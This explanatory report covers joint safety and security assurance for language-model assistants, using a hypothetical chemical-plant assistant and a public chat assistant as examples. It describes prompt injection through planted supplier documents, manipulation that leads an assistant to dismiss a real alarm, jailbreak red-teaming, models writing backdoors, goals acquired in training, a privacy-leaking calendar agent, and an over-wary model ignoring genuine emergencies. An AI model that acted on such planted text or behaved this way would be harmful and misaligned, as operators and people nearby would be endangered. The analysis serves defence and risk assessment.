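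With such a network, the plant could enter one approval rate for honest requests and another for manipulated ones, though somebody would still have to measure the second rate. Even without that rate, the tree shows that an attacker who gets a bad request approved must still wait for the shutdown function to fail or find a way to disable it. The plant can therefore reduce the danger from leaves B and C by guarding access to that function, even if it can't estimate how often either occurs.

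### Trials on a boat, a battery and a defence system

Torkildson and colleagues tried STPA and STPA-Sec on Revolt, a three-metre model of an autonomous cargo ship. The control actions they analysed covered the vessel's position, speed, course and access to its systems. One unsafe control action was a speed command that arrives too late because someone has jammed the Wi-Fi connection.

They then checked whether other security techniques would reveal threats that STPA-Sec had missed. A data flow diagram, which shows where information travels even if it doesn't control anything, revealed five more, mostly related to missing encryption. Misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse each function, revealed two. An attack tree and a business process diagram revealed one each, and a diagram of social relationships revealed none.

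The result for data flows matters for the plant assistant because a data flow diagram would include a supplier's document. An analyst who draws only the intended control structure could easily leave the document out, since it is not supposed to control anything.

Torkildson and colleagues analysed the boat a second time, starting with security, and found several more communications to protect, such as video from the cameras to the controllers. They recommend doing security analysis both before and after the safety analysis. But they already knew the boat from their first analysis, and might have found more the second time in any order. Separate teams using different orders would provide better evidence.

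In another trial, *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) applied STPA-Sec to the battery management system of a hybrid vehicle. It reports several limitations of the method and changes that made it better at identifying high-level security scenarios. From this trial, Johnson and Kelly conclude that STPA-Sec is most suitable for the concept phase, before detailed design, and can't meet all the needs of co-assurance by itself. Co-assurance means justifying confidence in safety and security together and making their effects on each other explicit. The conclusion seems right for the plant assistant too. An analyst can see from a diagram that a document may influence a request, but only tests on the chosen model will show which sentences in a document have that effect.

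Johnson and Kelly value the way SAHARA brings safety and security specialists together in workshops, but they warn that these workshops take a lot of time and assume that everyone present is competent for the task. Companies often have a large safety team and only a few security engineers, who can't attend every meeting.

They also point out that several major security patches may appear in less time than a joint analysis takes. The supplier might replace the plant assistant's model just as often. The plant wouldn't have to redo the whole analysis each time, because the losses, hazards and most of the control structure would stay the same, but its analysts would have to revisit the causal scenarios and repeat the tests behind leaves A to C. For reasons like these, Johnson and Kelly prefer separate analyses with planned exchanges of information, which they call the Safety-Security Assurance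 Framework.

In a more recent trial funded by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues combined STPA with threat modelling and studies of operators' tasks, decisions and fatigue (*Secure-by-design through Integrated Security, Safety and Human Factors*). They found important requirements in the overlaps between these analyses. For example, some security controls gave operators more work during urgent tasks. At the plant, asking for a password before every approval could stop an impostor but also delay an urgent reduction in temperature. Thron and colleagues did not compare their requirements with a document engineers had produced in the usual way, and have yet to evaluate the method in operation.

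Joint analysis is often defended on the grounds that it avoids duplicate work. *Towards Effective Safety and Cybersecurity Co-engineering in Critical Domains* (Babeshko, Illiashenko and Di Giandomenico, 2023) reviewed the nuclear, automotive and railway industries and found no practical confirmation that it saves effort or money. Language models may reduce the effort. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested them on STPA models that engineers and researchers had built, and reports high accuracy and savings in time. This could make it practical to repeat an analysis after every model update. But agreement with existing analyses is weak evidence that a language model would find an attack that human analysts had missed.

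### Applications to language models

Researchers have applied STPA to systems that contain language models several times since the start of 2025, though mainly to study accidents and loss of control. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) considers a system in which language models call other software. One of the control actions it examines is data scientists modifying the models. Whoever updates the plant's assistant likewise controls it, and can make it more or less likely to request 95 °C.

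*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses a frontier model that a company's software engineers use. An engineer can give the model instructions in a chat or shut down the running copy, and the model can write code and execute commands. The engineer's unsafe control actions include leaving a copy running after it has stopped responding and shutting one down while it is working normally. The model's include writing code with a vulnerability or a backdoor. A planted instruction or an employee's request could lead the model to write a backdoor, so the analysis could cover attackers without a new diagram.

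Some causes don't fit either category. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) examines an AI agent that flags conversations. In one scenario, training has led the agent to value privacy highly. In another, it has developed a separate goal of learning more from the internet and from other agents. These scenarios are hypothetical, but they suggest that analysts of the plant assistant should add goals the model acquired in training to their list of causes, alongside the honest error, the manipulative technician and the poisoned document.

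In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) extend STPA from losses to rules that a program can check. Their example is an assistant that resolves calendar conflicts. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the assistant, with no attacker involved, moves a work meeting and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues.

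To derive the rules, Doshi and colleagues list the people affected, what each of them values, and how the assistant could damage it. The user values privacy, and the user's coworkers value prompt notice of changes. The resulting rules include that emails must exclude information that should be kept private from the recipient, and that the assistant must email everyone attending an event after every change to it. A program searched a formal model of the system for privacy leaks, checking all sequences of events up to a set length. It quickly found leaks when the model had no such rules. With the rules and the required confirmations, it found none, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings. The result is the same whether a leak would have come from a mistake or an attack, provided that the private information is labeled correctly.

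Other researchers start from attacks. *ATAG* (2025) extends an existing program for drawing attack graphs, which show how an attacker can move from one weakness to the next. It applies the extended program to two applications built from several AI agents. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses trees of attacks and defences that can combine ordinary hacking with manipulation through conversation. It estimates likelihood using exploitability scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way of rating software flaws.

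Engineers can use the trees even when they know only part of a system, which suits an owner who buys a model and can't inspect it. The CVSS scores are less suitable as estimates of likelihood because they only describe how easy an attack is, like attack feasibility in the car standard. CVSS also rates attack complexity only as low or high, so a jailbreak that takes ten minutes and one that takes six hours could get the same rating.

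### The public chat assistant

For the chat assistant, an analyst can easily name a loss, such as a death after a user follows a poison recipe from the assistant. The hazard is that the assistant has given a usable recipe to a person who may cause harm with it. As with the data sheet, the analyst can include both the poisoner and the careless student without deciding which one is typing.

The unsafe control action is harder to define. The plant's analysts could say that any request above 80 °C was unsafe for that batch. Analysts can't set such a limit for an explanation of a poison's effects, because the same explanation may help a nurse or a poisoner. The feedback is also poor, because the developer rarely learns what a user did with an answer.

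Besides controlling the answer, the developer can refuse a request, direct the user to a crisis line, ask a person to review the conversation or suspend the account. STPA-Sec works reasonably well for these actions. For suspensions, an analyst would record two possible failures, a stalker keeping his account and a user in despair losing his, and would see that the developer needs a way to tell these users apart before it automates the decision.

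Torkildson and colleagues also noticed that STPA-Sec can overlook an information leak that doesn't lead to a safety hazard. This weakness matters for chat assistants because nearly everything they produce is information. Analysts can correct for it by listing harmful disclosures among the losses, as they did for the poison recipe, but they would have to do the same for false clinical reports, delusions, hacking instructions and anything else harmful that users might get from the assistant.

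Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar assistant partly because they consider general-purpose agents difficult to secure, since their wide scope makes it hard to state precise safety requirements. The plant's owner can likewise restrict the assistant to questions about the plant and requests for a few settings. The developer of the public chat assistant can analyse poison recipes and account suspensions in the same detail, but has no complete list of losses from which to derive the rest of the analysis.

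## How can one assurance case cover both accident and attack?

Once the plant's analysts have worked out how the assistant could overheat the reactor, they still have to convince others, such as a regulator or an insurer, that the danger is under control. The reactor already has a safety case, but its engineers wrote it before the assistant arrived and without attackers in mind. The company can revise that case to cover attacks, or its security team can write a separate argument, which the two teams then link to the safety case.

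### Revising an existing safety case

*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) revises the existing case on the principle that "if it's not secure, it's not safe". It sets out the case as claims, arguments and evidence. At the reactor, one claim might be that the shutdown function closes the inflow valve when the temperature is too high. The evidence would be test records, and the argument would explain why they justify the claim.

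Engineers take each claim and ask whether the possibility of an attack changes the claim, the argument for it or their trust in the evidence. They look for security controls that would support the revised claims, work out how those controls affect the design, and repeat the review. The hazards stay the same, but engineers may have to revise their estimate of how likely each one is to lead to an accident, because they can no longer assume that everybody means well.

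Bloomfield and colleagues demonstrate this on an outline case for a device such as an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate. The top claim is that the device in use delivers its service "OK", meaning that it works, staff can operate it and it is safe. They split this into two claims, that the device is OK now and that it will be OK in future, and then break down the first.

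| Claim in the safety case | What changes when engineers consider attack |
|---|---|
| The device in use delivers its service | They state their assumptions about attackers, and add claims that the device protects confidential information and gives nobody a means of attacking it or other systems |
| Staff have configured it correctly | They add independent checks and restrict access to the configuration tools |
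| Staff know how to use it | They add security to the training |
| The delivered device is equivalent to the one that somebody evaluated | The wording stays the same, but the claim matters much more because somebody could tamper with the device on its way to the hospital |
| The developers have dealt with hazards and vulnerabilities | They also examine the development tools, which could insert malicious code or deliberately leave out findings |
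| The device will be OK in future | They add malicious events to the component failures and other harmless changes already covered |

The explicit threat model in the first row lists the attackers, their resources, and the protection that others are assumed to provide, such as a guarded building. Safety cases often leave such assumptions about the environment unstated. Writing them down lets a reviewer check each one, which partly answers Ladkin's complaint about the security environment in IEC TR 63069.

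The claim about the future changes the most when the case must also cover attack. Engineers can estimate how fast a relay wears out, but an unchanged security control can suddenly become useless when somebody discovers a way around it. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that attackers' growing abilities may affect how long a manufacturer can expect its equipment to stay in service. They want the case to cover both preventing malicious events and responding to them.

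They also match security claims to controls in a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For correct configuration, the controls include separating duties and giving each user only the privileges the job requires. At the plant, this would mean letting the assistant request changes only to the few settings technicians need.

Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a significant part of a safety case has to address security explicitly, sometimes with substantial changes to the design. They show this on a skeleton case, not one for a real device, and say that a real case would have to justify each claim more carefully. They also expect it to be difficult to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the usual test in British safety regulation. The approach has spread nonetheless. NPSA, the UK government's authority on protective security, publishes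 a code of practice for the railways that sets out principles and actions for security-informed safety.

### How strong an attacker?

No plant can withstand every conceivable attacker, so the threat model needs an upper limit, which the design basis threat sets. Attackers beyond that limit are either ones the engineers considered but judged not credible or ones nobody thought of. Bloomfield and colleagues say that engineers can often make a system resilient to threats within the design basis, but that threats beyond it are a "more formidable challenge". They suggest adding an explicit claim about resilience to the assurance case, so that it also covers adaptation and recovery.

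The plant might define its design basis threat as a technician with a valid login who has practised for 40 hours on a rented copy of the model. He can plant one document among the suppliers' files and make 20 attempts at the plant before anyone notices. He works alone, can't edit the batch record and can't reach the shutdown function. The security team has to justify each of these assumed limits. A technician and a supervisor who conspire would be beyond the design basis, and the company has to decide openly whether to accept that risk.

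It is realistic to assume that attackers can practise. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher analysed a research vehicle with learned components and assumed sophisticated attackers with expert knowledge of it. They reasoned that once such a vehicle is on sale, an attacker can buy one and practise on it. An attacker can rent a language model to practise on for far less than the price of a car.

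A limit stated in hours also needs a date, because once someone publishes a new technique, 40 hours of practice may achieve what used to take 400. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore include a step in the accompanying risk assessment to check whether the design basis threats are still appropriate.

The public chat assistant has so many users that some will exceed almost any limit. If one person in a million is willing and able to do more than the design basis allows, a plant with 30 technicians has about a 0.003% chance of employing such a person, whereas an assistant with 10 million users has about ten of them. Recovery is also harder for the assistant's developer, because nobody can take back a poison recipe the way a plant can cool an overheating reactor. Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish harms that allow recovery from those that don't, such as the loss of secret information.

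### Keeping two arguments

Johnson and Kelly prefer to analyse safety and security separately, and in their Safety-Security Assurance Framework each team also builds its own argument. The teams exchange information at synchronisation points, having agreed in advance what to share. Johnson and Kelly call this independent co-assurance.

To give both arguments the same structure, they took principles that Hawkins, Habli and Kelly had found in software safety standards and rewrote them for security:

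1. Engineers define security requirements that address the software's contribution to the system's vulnerabilities.
2. They preserve the intent of those requirements when they break them down into more detailed ones.
3. The software satisfies the requirements.
4. Engineers identify and mitigate any vulnerabilities that the software's behaviour introduces.
5. Their confidence that they have followed these principles is in proportion to the software's contribution to the overall risk.

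Johnson and Kelly number the last principle "4+1" because it applies to all the others. They admit the common structure looks like an exercise in renaming, but argue that it gives the teams a basis for communication. The second principle shows how a requirement can go wrong in a language model. The plant may want the assistant to obey only authorised instructions. If the supplier turns this requirement into training examples in which the model ignores every command in a document, the model may also ignore the emergency procedure in the plant's own manual.

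Johnson and Kelly reject a single merged process because the two disciplines start from different assumptions. Safety engineers value openness and assume a benevolent operator, while security engineers assume an intelligent opponent and regard secrecy as a legitimate protection. A transparent safety argument can show an attacker the system's weaknesses. Safety goals are also often non-negotiable, whereas security teams spend in proportion to the threat. Johnson and Kelly believe a single score for both kinds of risk would discard too much information about uncertainty. They add that specialists can be overconfident about a field they don't know.

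Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, adds that safety work may start months before security work, and with separate arguments the safety team doesn't have to wait. These are good practical reasons, but neither work compares separate teams with a merged one on the same system. Johnson and Kelly also object that industry has not widely adopted any merged method, but at the time it had not widely adopted their method either.

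### Linking the arguments

Johnson's process has five steps. The teams first agree on their shared goals, a dictionary of terms and the synchronisation points. Each team then sets out its own process and builds its own argument. Finally, the teams link the results and update the links whenever either side learns something new. They don't need to share every definition. "Likelihood" may mean a measured failure rate to one team and a judgement about attackers to the other, as long as both know the difference.

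Johnson illustrates the links with an insulin pump. The pump's safety argument includes the claim that its designers have adequately mitigated the danger of a command to deliver too much insulin. A fault tree supports this claim, and one of its events is a malicious command. Johnson links that event to the same event in the security team's attack tree, which also includes the ways an attacker could cause it and the protections that block them. If somebody finds a way round a protection, safety engineers can see from the link that the safety claim has lost its support, without studying the attack tree.

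Such a discovery happened in October 2016, when three weaknesses in a real pump, the Animas OneTouch Ping, became public. The pump sent its messages unencrypted and paired too weakly with its controlling device, so an attacker could trigger an unwanted dose. It also accepted messages that an attacker had recorded and resent. Johnson's links would have led the manufacturer from these weaknesses to the safety claim they damaged, but not to a way of fixing the problem.

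A learned component makes the links between security and safety harder to find. Johnson imagines a pump whose software learns how to control a patient's insulin. A thief who sends the pump many messages to copy the manufacturer's model might cause an overdose as a side effect. Likewise, a technician who practises on the live plant assistant may send the supervisor dangerous requests before he intends any harm.

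The links support a further argument about interaction risks, the risks that pass from one discipline to the other. Johnson compares making this argument to the work of a system integrator, who manages the interfaces between components. Johnson applied a checklist to published guidance on hospital infusion pumps and found three interaction risks that the guidance did not list. For example, safety engineers had rated a low battery as a moderate hazard, but an attacker might exploit it in many connected pumps at once. This suggests that the method prompts useful questions, but Johnson worked alone and from existing documents, so it is less certain how well two busy teams would use it.

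### From framework to guidance

The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) uses the framework as the basis for a co-assurance case. It addresses a gap in existing guidance, which calls for safety and security teams to interact but gives little detail on how to structure the resulting argument. It extends the technical principles in a code of practice from the Institution of Engineering and Technology. Vankeirsbilck, in *Co assuring Security and Safety during software Development*, lists 15 principles in that code. They include the principles that the board is accountable for both safety and security, and that the organisation defines how it governs the interaction between them.

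In Johnson's framework, the co-assurance case adds two arguments to the separate safety and security arguments. The first is about interaction risks and uses the links as evidence. The second is about why the people and the process deserve confidence, for instance whether the right specialists attended and who had the authority to accept a risk. The club's page *Security Informed Safety Working Group* describes the practical aim as aligning safety and security activities over a project's life so that each informs the other. The group was still working on how to evaluate risk where safety and security meet, and was considering risks that emerge during operation, which matter most for a model that keeps changing.

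### Recording doubts

A company that wants to use its assistant will tend to notice evidence in its favour. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) try to counter this bias with defeaters, which are recorded doubts about any part of an assurance case. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't justify the claim, such as too few tests. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Engineers have to refute each defeater, change the system or the case to remove it, or accept it openly as a remaining risk.

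They also ask how well each piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One measure of this, for evidence e and claim c, is

weight = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose the claim is that the plant assistant resists the technician in the design basis threat, and the evidence is that it passed a fixed collection of known attacks. A resistant model might pass 95% of the time. A vulnerable one might pass 80% of the time, because its developer has trained it on similar attacks. The weight is then 0.15 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.09. Now suppose the evidence is that skilled testers who adapt to the model's answers failed to break it in 40 hours. If that happens with 90% of resistant models and 10% of vulnerable ones, the weight is 0.8.

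These figures are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby think "low", "medium" and "high" are usually enough. But the difference is realistic, since Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did far better against a fixed collection of attacks than against an adaptive attacker.

Bloomfield and Rushby require a finished case to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Engineers can meet this standard for a simple program that rejects any temperature above a limit, but not for a claim that the assistant will always resist manipulation, because a new jailbreak could credibly appear next month. They must either weaken that claim, perhaps by limiting it to the design basis threat and a fixed period, or avoid relying on it.

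A company can also ask a different team to build a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. One strong defeater is enough for the countercase to succeed, just as an attacker needs only one vulnerability. At the plant, this would give people who try to manipulate the assistant a formal place in the case rather than in a separate report.

### A short case for the plant assistant

The plant's engineers could start by reviewing the existing safety case for attack, and then divide the claims between the two teams. The result might look like this:

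```
Within the design basis threat, the assistant does not
raise the risk of a reactor accident above the tolerable level
├── Safety argument
│   ├── 1. A separate program rejects requests above the batch limit
│   └── 2. If a technician reports overheating, the assistant
│          requests a lower setting
├── Security argument
│   ├── 3. The attacker cannot change the program or the batch record
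│   └── 4. The attacker cannot stop the assistant from requesting
│          a lower setting
└── Interaction argument
    ├── 5. Claims 1 and 2 still hold under attack, because 3 and 4 do
    └── 6. Security controls do not delay an urgent request
```

Claim 1 deals with the supplier's sentence about 95 °C. If the batch record is right, the program also prevents the extra overheatings that honest errors would cause. But the program can't reject a request the assistant never makes. If a planted document describes high readings as a known sensor fault, the assistant may tell the technician not to worry. Claims 2 and 4 therefore depend on how the model behaves and are much weaker than claims 1 and 3.

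The engineers would record their doubts beside the claims:

| Claim | Doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The batch record may be out of date | Two people check it before each batch |
| 2 | Testers used only honest reports and genuine documents | Repeat the tests with planted documents |
| 4 | Testers persuaded the assistant to dismiss a real alarm | Send every alarm straight to the supervisor as well |
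| 4 | Somebody may publish a better technique | Accept the risk until the next review, and stop relying on the assistant if a technique appears sooner |

The third doubt is a rebutting defeater, and the engineers have to change the plant to address it. After the change, the supervisor learns of the overheating even if the assistant says nothing. Claim 4 is still false as written, so the engineers also have to replace it with a weaker one, for example that the supervisor receives the alarm whatever the assistant does.

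At the synchronisation points, the teams would exchange specific information:

| Event | Safety team provides | Security team provides |
|---|---|---|
| New batch recipe | The new limit and the consequences of exceeding it | Who could alter the record |
| New model version | The behaviours that the safety argument relies on | Results of attacks on that version |
| New attack technique | The worst the assistant could do if it works | How much skill and access it requires |
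| Dangerous request in operation | The state of the reactor and the document involved | Whether somebody planted the document |

The developer of the public chat assistant has no earlier safety case to revise. It can still use defeaters and separate teams, but it has to start from other claims about misuse.

### One update, two arguments

Suppose the assistant's supplier retrains the model to resist planted instructions. Before the update, a planted document stopped the assistant from requesting a lower setting in 10% of attempts, and afterwards it does so in 1%. The security team would gladly approve the new version. But the model has also become warier of genuine emergency procedures, and now fails to act on 5% of honest reports of overheating instead of 1%. With ten honest reports and one attack a year, the expected number of failures changes from

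10 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.20 per year

to

10 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.51 per year

The security update has more than doubled the number of dangerous failures, but it would be worthwhile if there were five or more attacks a year. Nobody knows how many attacks to expect, but the two teams now know that accepting the update means believing there will be at least five a year. Neither team could have worked out this threshold from its own test results.

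The figures are hypothetical, but such side effects do occur. For example, Anthropic's filter for hacking requests seems to have made prompt injection easier. Retraining a model to fix a safety problem could also weaken security. If the model learns to act quickly on urgent messages, it may do so even when a saboteur sends them.

The plant's teams therefore need a synchronisation point at every model update. Johnson's framework allows this, because it lets engineers choose the number of points and extends them into operation. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher also recommend reviewing the hazard analysis after any update to a safety-related component and whenever new information about threats appears. For the infusion pump, Bloomfield and colleagues found it tricky to show that a delivered device matches the evaluated one after a "small" change to its software. The supplier of a hosted language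 model may replace the model overnight without changing its name.

Old evidence needs the same scrutiny. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, which testers use to judge whether a result is correct. They conclude that if testers validated the oracle on a previous version of a system and the requirements have since changed slightly, that evidence has no value unless somebody knows more about the change. The plant's engineers rarely know exactly what retraining has changed in the model.

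### When attacks arrive faster than reviews

Industry can be slow to fix security weaknesses in safety equipment. In 2004, Idaho National Laboratory described how an attacker could damage a power generator by reconnecting it while it was out of step with the grid. The laboratory destroyed a generator this way in its 2007 Aurora test. Six years later, only two suppliers of protective relays offered a device to prevent this kind of damage. Johnson says such fixes can take years, partly because engineers have to recertify significant changes to safety-related systems.

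Jailbreaks appear much faster. If two relevant techniques appear each month and a safety review takes three months, about six techniques are waiting for review at any time. The plant can install the supplier's fix at once and run a model that its safety case doesn't describe, or it can wait and run a model with a known weakness.

A better option is to agree in advance on a restricted mode, in which the assistant answers questions but can't send requests. The safety team reviews this mode once, including what happens when technicians have to make every request themselves. The security team can then switch to it within minutes of learning about a serious attack, and both teams can review the fix while the restricted mode is on. This works only if the plant runs safely without the assistant's requests, and if managers don't punish the engineer who turns those requests off. The assistant's bad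 advice could still mislead a technician, so for some attacks the plant would have to switch the assistant off completely.

Software can also speed up the review. Bloomfield and Rushby took part in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which tools fed new analyses directly into assurance cases. They say the programme showed that more automation is feasible, although some of the tools were immature. Such tools could rerun the plant's tests overnight and mark the affected claims, and engineers could judge the results in the morning. The tools would not find an attack that nobody had thought of. Johnson concedes the same limitation, since engineers can't link a risk to the safety argument before they know about it.

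### Are two teams still worth having?

If both teams have to examine every update, the company might prefer to merge them. Defenders of separate teams reply that different experts find different faults. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise expect a separate team to raise unexpected doubts when it builds a countercase. Torkildson and colleagues' work on the model ship gives this some support, because they used other security techniques to find threats that their joint analysis had missed. But the same researchers used all the techniques, so this is evidence for using different methods and only indirectly for keeping separate teams.

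Separate teams can also miss the same problem for different reasons, as with the supplier's data sheet. Johnson accepts that synchronisation creates extra work and still requires people who understand both fields. A sensible arrangement would keep the specialists apart for most of their work, but make one person responsible for the interaction argument, with the authority to refuse an update.

The company would also need a different contract with its supplier, one that lets it stay on a fixed version of the model, receive notice of each update, and test the new version before its technicians use it. Both teams should test the same version, with the same instructions and documents, and record that version on every piece of evidence. In medicine, ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025) already covers assurance cases that manufacturers and healthcare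 organisations can use to tell each other about risks.

There are few working examples to copy. The UK government's *Cyber Security Advisory* (November 2025) said that there were so far no model tools or practices for integrating safety and human factors work with its Secure by Design approach. A small plant may not be able to afford a joint review every month. It could update its model less often, but it would then spend longer running a version whose weaknesses attackers have had time to study.

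## How do developers of frontier models argue that misuse risk is acceptable?

The chemical plant can put a simple program between its assistant and the reactor, but the developer of a public chat assistant has no equivalent, because the answer itself is the harmful product. The developer can instead argue that the model doesn't know enough to be dangerous, or that its safeguards are hard enough to defeat. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the first argument an inability safety case and uses the second for models that have dangerous capabilities.

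The first argument is becoming less convincing for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A developer whose model can do this has to show how much its safeguards reduce the risk.

### From red team to risk estimate

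*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out a hypothetical developer's argument that misuse risk is acceptable. The top-level claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, increases the expected harm from misuse by no more than a threshold T, measured for example in deaths per year. Experts first identify the route by which the model could help attackers enough to raise the risk above T, and argue that no other route would do so. The attacker on that route works alone, has little or no relevant experience and can spend less than $30,000.

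The developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It also filters requests and answers, checks users' identities, and bans people who keep making suspicious requests. It pays for reports of jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice to buy, and retrains its models against known jailbreaks every 24 hours.

A red team then measures how long these safeguards delay an attacker. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps of the attack, and each tester tries to get the model to answer as many of them as possible. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from the same model without safeguards. This produces a curve for each tester of requests answered against hours spent.

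Real bans would keep interrupting the testers' work, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team finds out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks.

The estimate is cautious only if the testers are at least as good as the attackers. The developer therefore hires testers with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them for success, and gives them whatever information and money a novice could get. Testers are not allowed to own shares in the company, because shareholders would profit from a release. They can also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs answers to particular ones.

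The next step turns hours into harm:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the harm from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the first case contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, which must be a misprint, given how it defines the terms.)

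The developer estimates p(t) for the protected assistant by taking the curve for the unprotected one and shifting it later by the time the red team took to defeat the safeguards. If that took twenty weeks, an attacker has the same chance of success after thirty weeks as he would have had after ten with an unprotected assistant.

### The calculation with numbers

Suppose the harm is a mass poisoning. Each year 100 people start planning one, and half of those still working give up every five weeks. Anyone who finishes the work has a one in ten chance of success, and a success kills 50 people. Expected deaths per year are then

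100 × 50 × 0.1 × (½)^(weeks of work ÷ 5)

| Situation | Weeks of work | Share who persist | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 1 in 256 | 2.0 |
| Unprotected assistant | 10 | 1 in 4 | 125 |
| Protected assistant | 30 | 1 in 64 | 7.8 |

The protected assistant adds 5.9 deaths a year, so a developer with a threshold of 10 could release it. If defeating the safeguards took 30 weeks instead of 20, the assistant would save attackers no time and add no deaths.

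The result is much more sensitive to some inputs than to others:

| Change to the example | Deaths added per year |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Twice as many people try | 11.7 |
| Each success kills twice as many | 11.7 |
| Defeating the safeguards takes 10 weeks, not 20 | 29.3 |
| Attackers are twice as patient | 31.3 |

Time and patience affect the result most because they are in the exponent, while the other inputs only multiply it. The red team can measure the time, but nobody can test how patient poisoners are. Clymer and colleagues ask experts to estimate both patience and the number of attempts. If the estimated number of attempts is wrong by a factor of ten, the result will be too, and such errors are easy to make about events this rare.

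Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say some of its assumptions are false, but that all of them can be made cautious. For example, the model holds a and D fixed, although an assistant might encourage more people to try or make a successful attack deadlier. They still think an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right as long as the developer publishes the inputs, because critics can then object to particular numbers.

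The added risk also depends on the choice of baseline. If a rival's assistant already lets attackers finish in 30 weeks, the new assistant adds no risk relative to that baseline, although 7.8 people a year are still expected to die. Several developers could each make this argument about the others, and all would be below their thresholds.

### After somebody publishes a jailbreak

A public release exposes the safeguards to far more people than any red team employs, so Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working throughout deployment and search the internet and black markets as an attacker would. If risk is forecast to exceed the threshold T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

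They simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to check whether a month is short enough. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices still had to do the rest of the work.

In the poisoning example, a universal jailbreak cuts the work from 30 weeks to 10. If defeating the safeguards had slowed every stage equally, everyone already partway through now moves three times as fast, so the expected death rate jumps from 7.8 a year to 23 on the first day and reaches 71 after four weeks. The developer met its threshold of 10 deaths a year at release, but it can't claim that responding within a month would keep the risk below it. To do so, it would need a much larger margin from the start.

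Clymer and colleagues leave faster attacks as an open problem and say this kind of case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. Their argument therefore doesn't cover the man who gets one poison recipe from the chat assistant in an evening. He is dangerous to the people around him, but he doesn't spend the weeks of effort over which safeguards could discourage him.

### What the companies commit to

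Leading developers use parts of this reasoning, but their published standards are mostly qualitative. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Staff set out the evidence in a Safeguards Report, and an internal advisory group reviews the remaining risk, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on legal requirements in May and said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. By August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

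Astra is a good test of how OpenAI applies the framework because it was the first model the company rated "Critical" for hacking, the level above High. OpenAI said severe harm could come from malicious people using the model or from the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. The company delayed parts of the release to strengthen its safeguards, and initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

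OpenAI then concluded that the remaining risk was low enough. Its announcement supports this with a description of the testing and with refusal rates, which are higher for Astra than for its predecessor. It includes no estimate of how many attackers would persist or how much harm they would do, so readers can't calculate an expected loss.

Google has gone further in using the term "safety case". In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it would make a model with critical capabilities generally available only after a corporate governance body approved its safety case, and that staff would update the case after release. A September post from Google DeepMind (2025) added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable.

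The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, published on 17 April. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary by outside commentators, says that assessments now begin at lower capability levels and that security for misuse risks must cover insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing. These security levels mainly concern people who might steal the model. Good protection against theft is not evidence that the safeguards will stop a user with a jailbreak, who doesn't need to steal the model to misuse it.

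Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since 8 July, is the most specific about attackers. It recommends that any developer whose model reaches one of these capabilities make a "strong argument" that the attackers beside it will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe:

| Capability of the model | Attackers the argument must cover |
|---|---|
| Helping people make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams, such as people with an undergraduate science degree |
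| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | Any users, including those backed by leading states, and the developer's own staff up to the chief executive |

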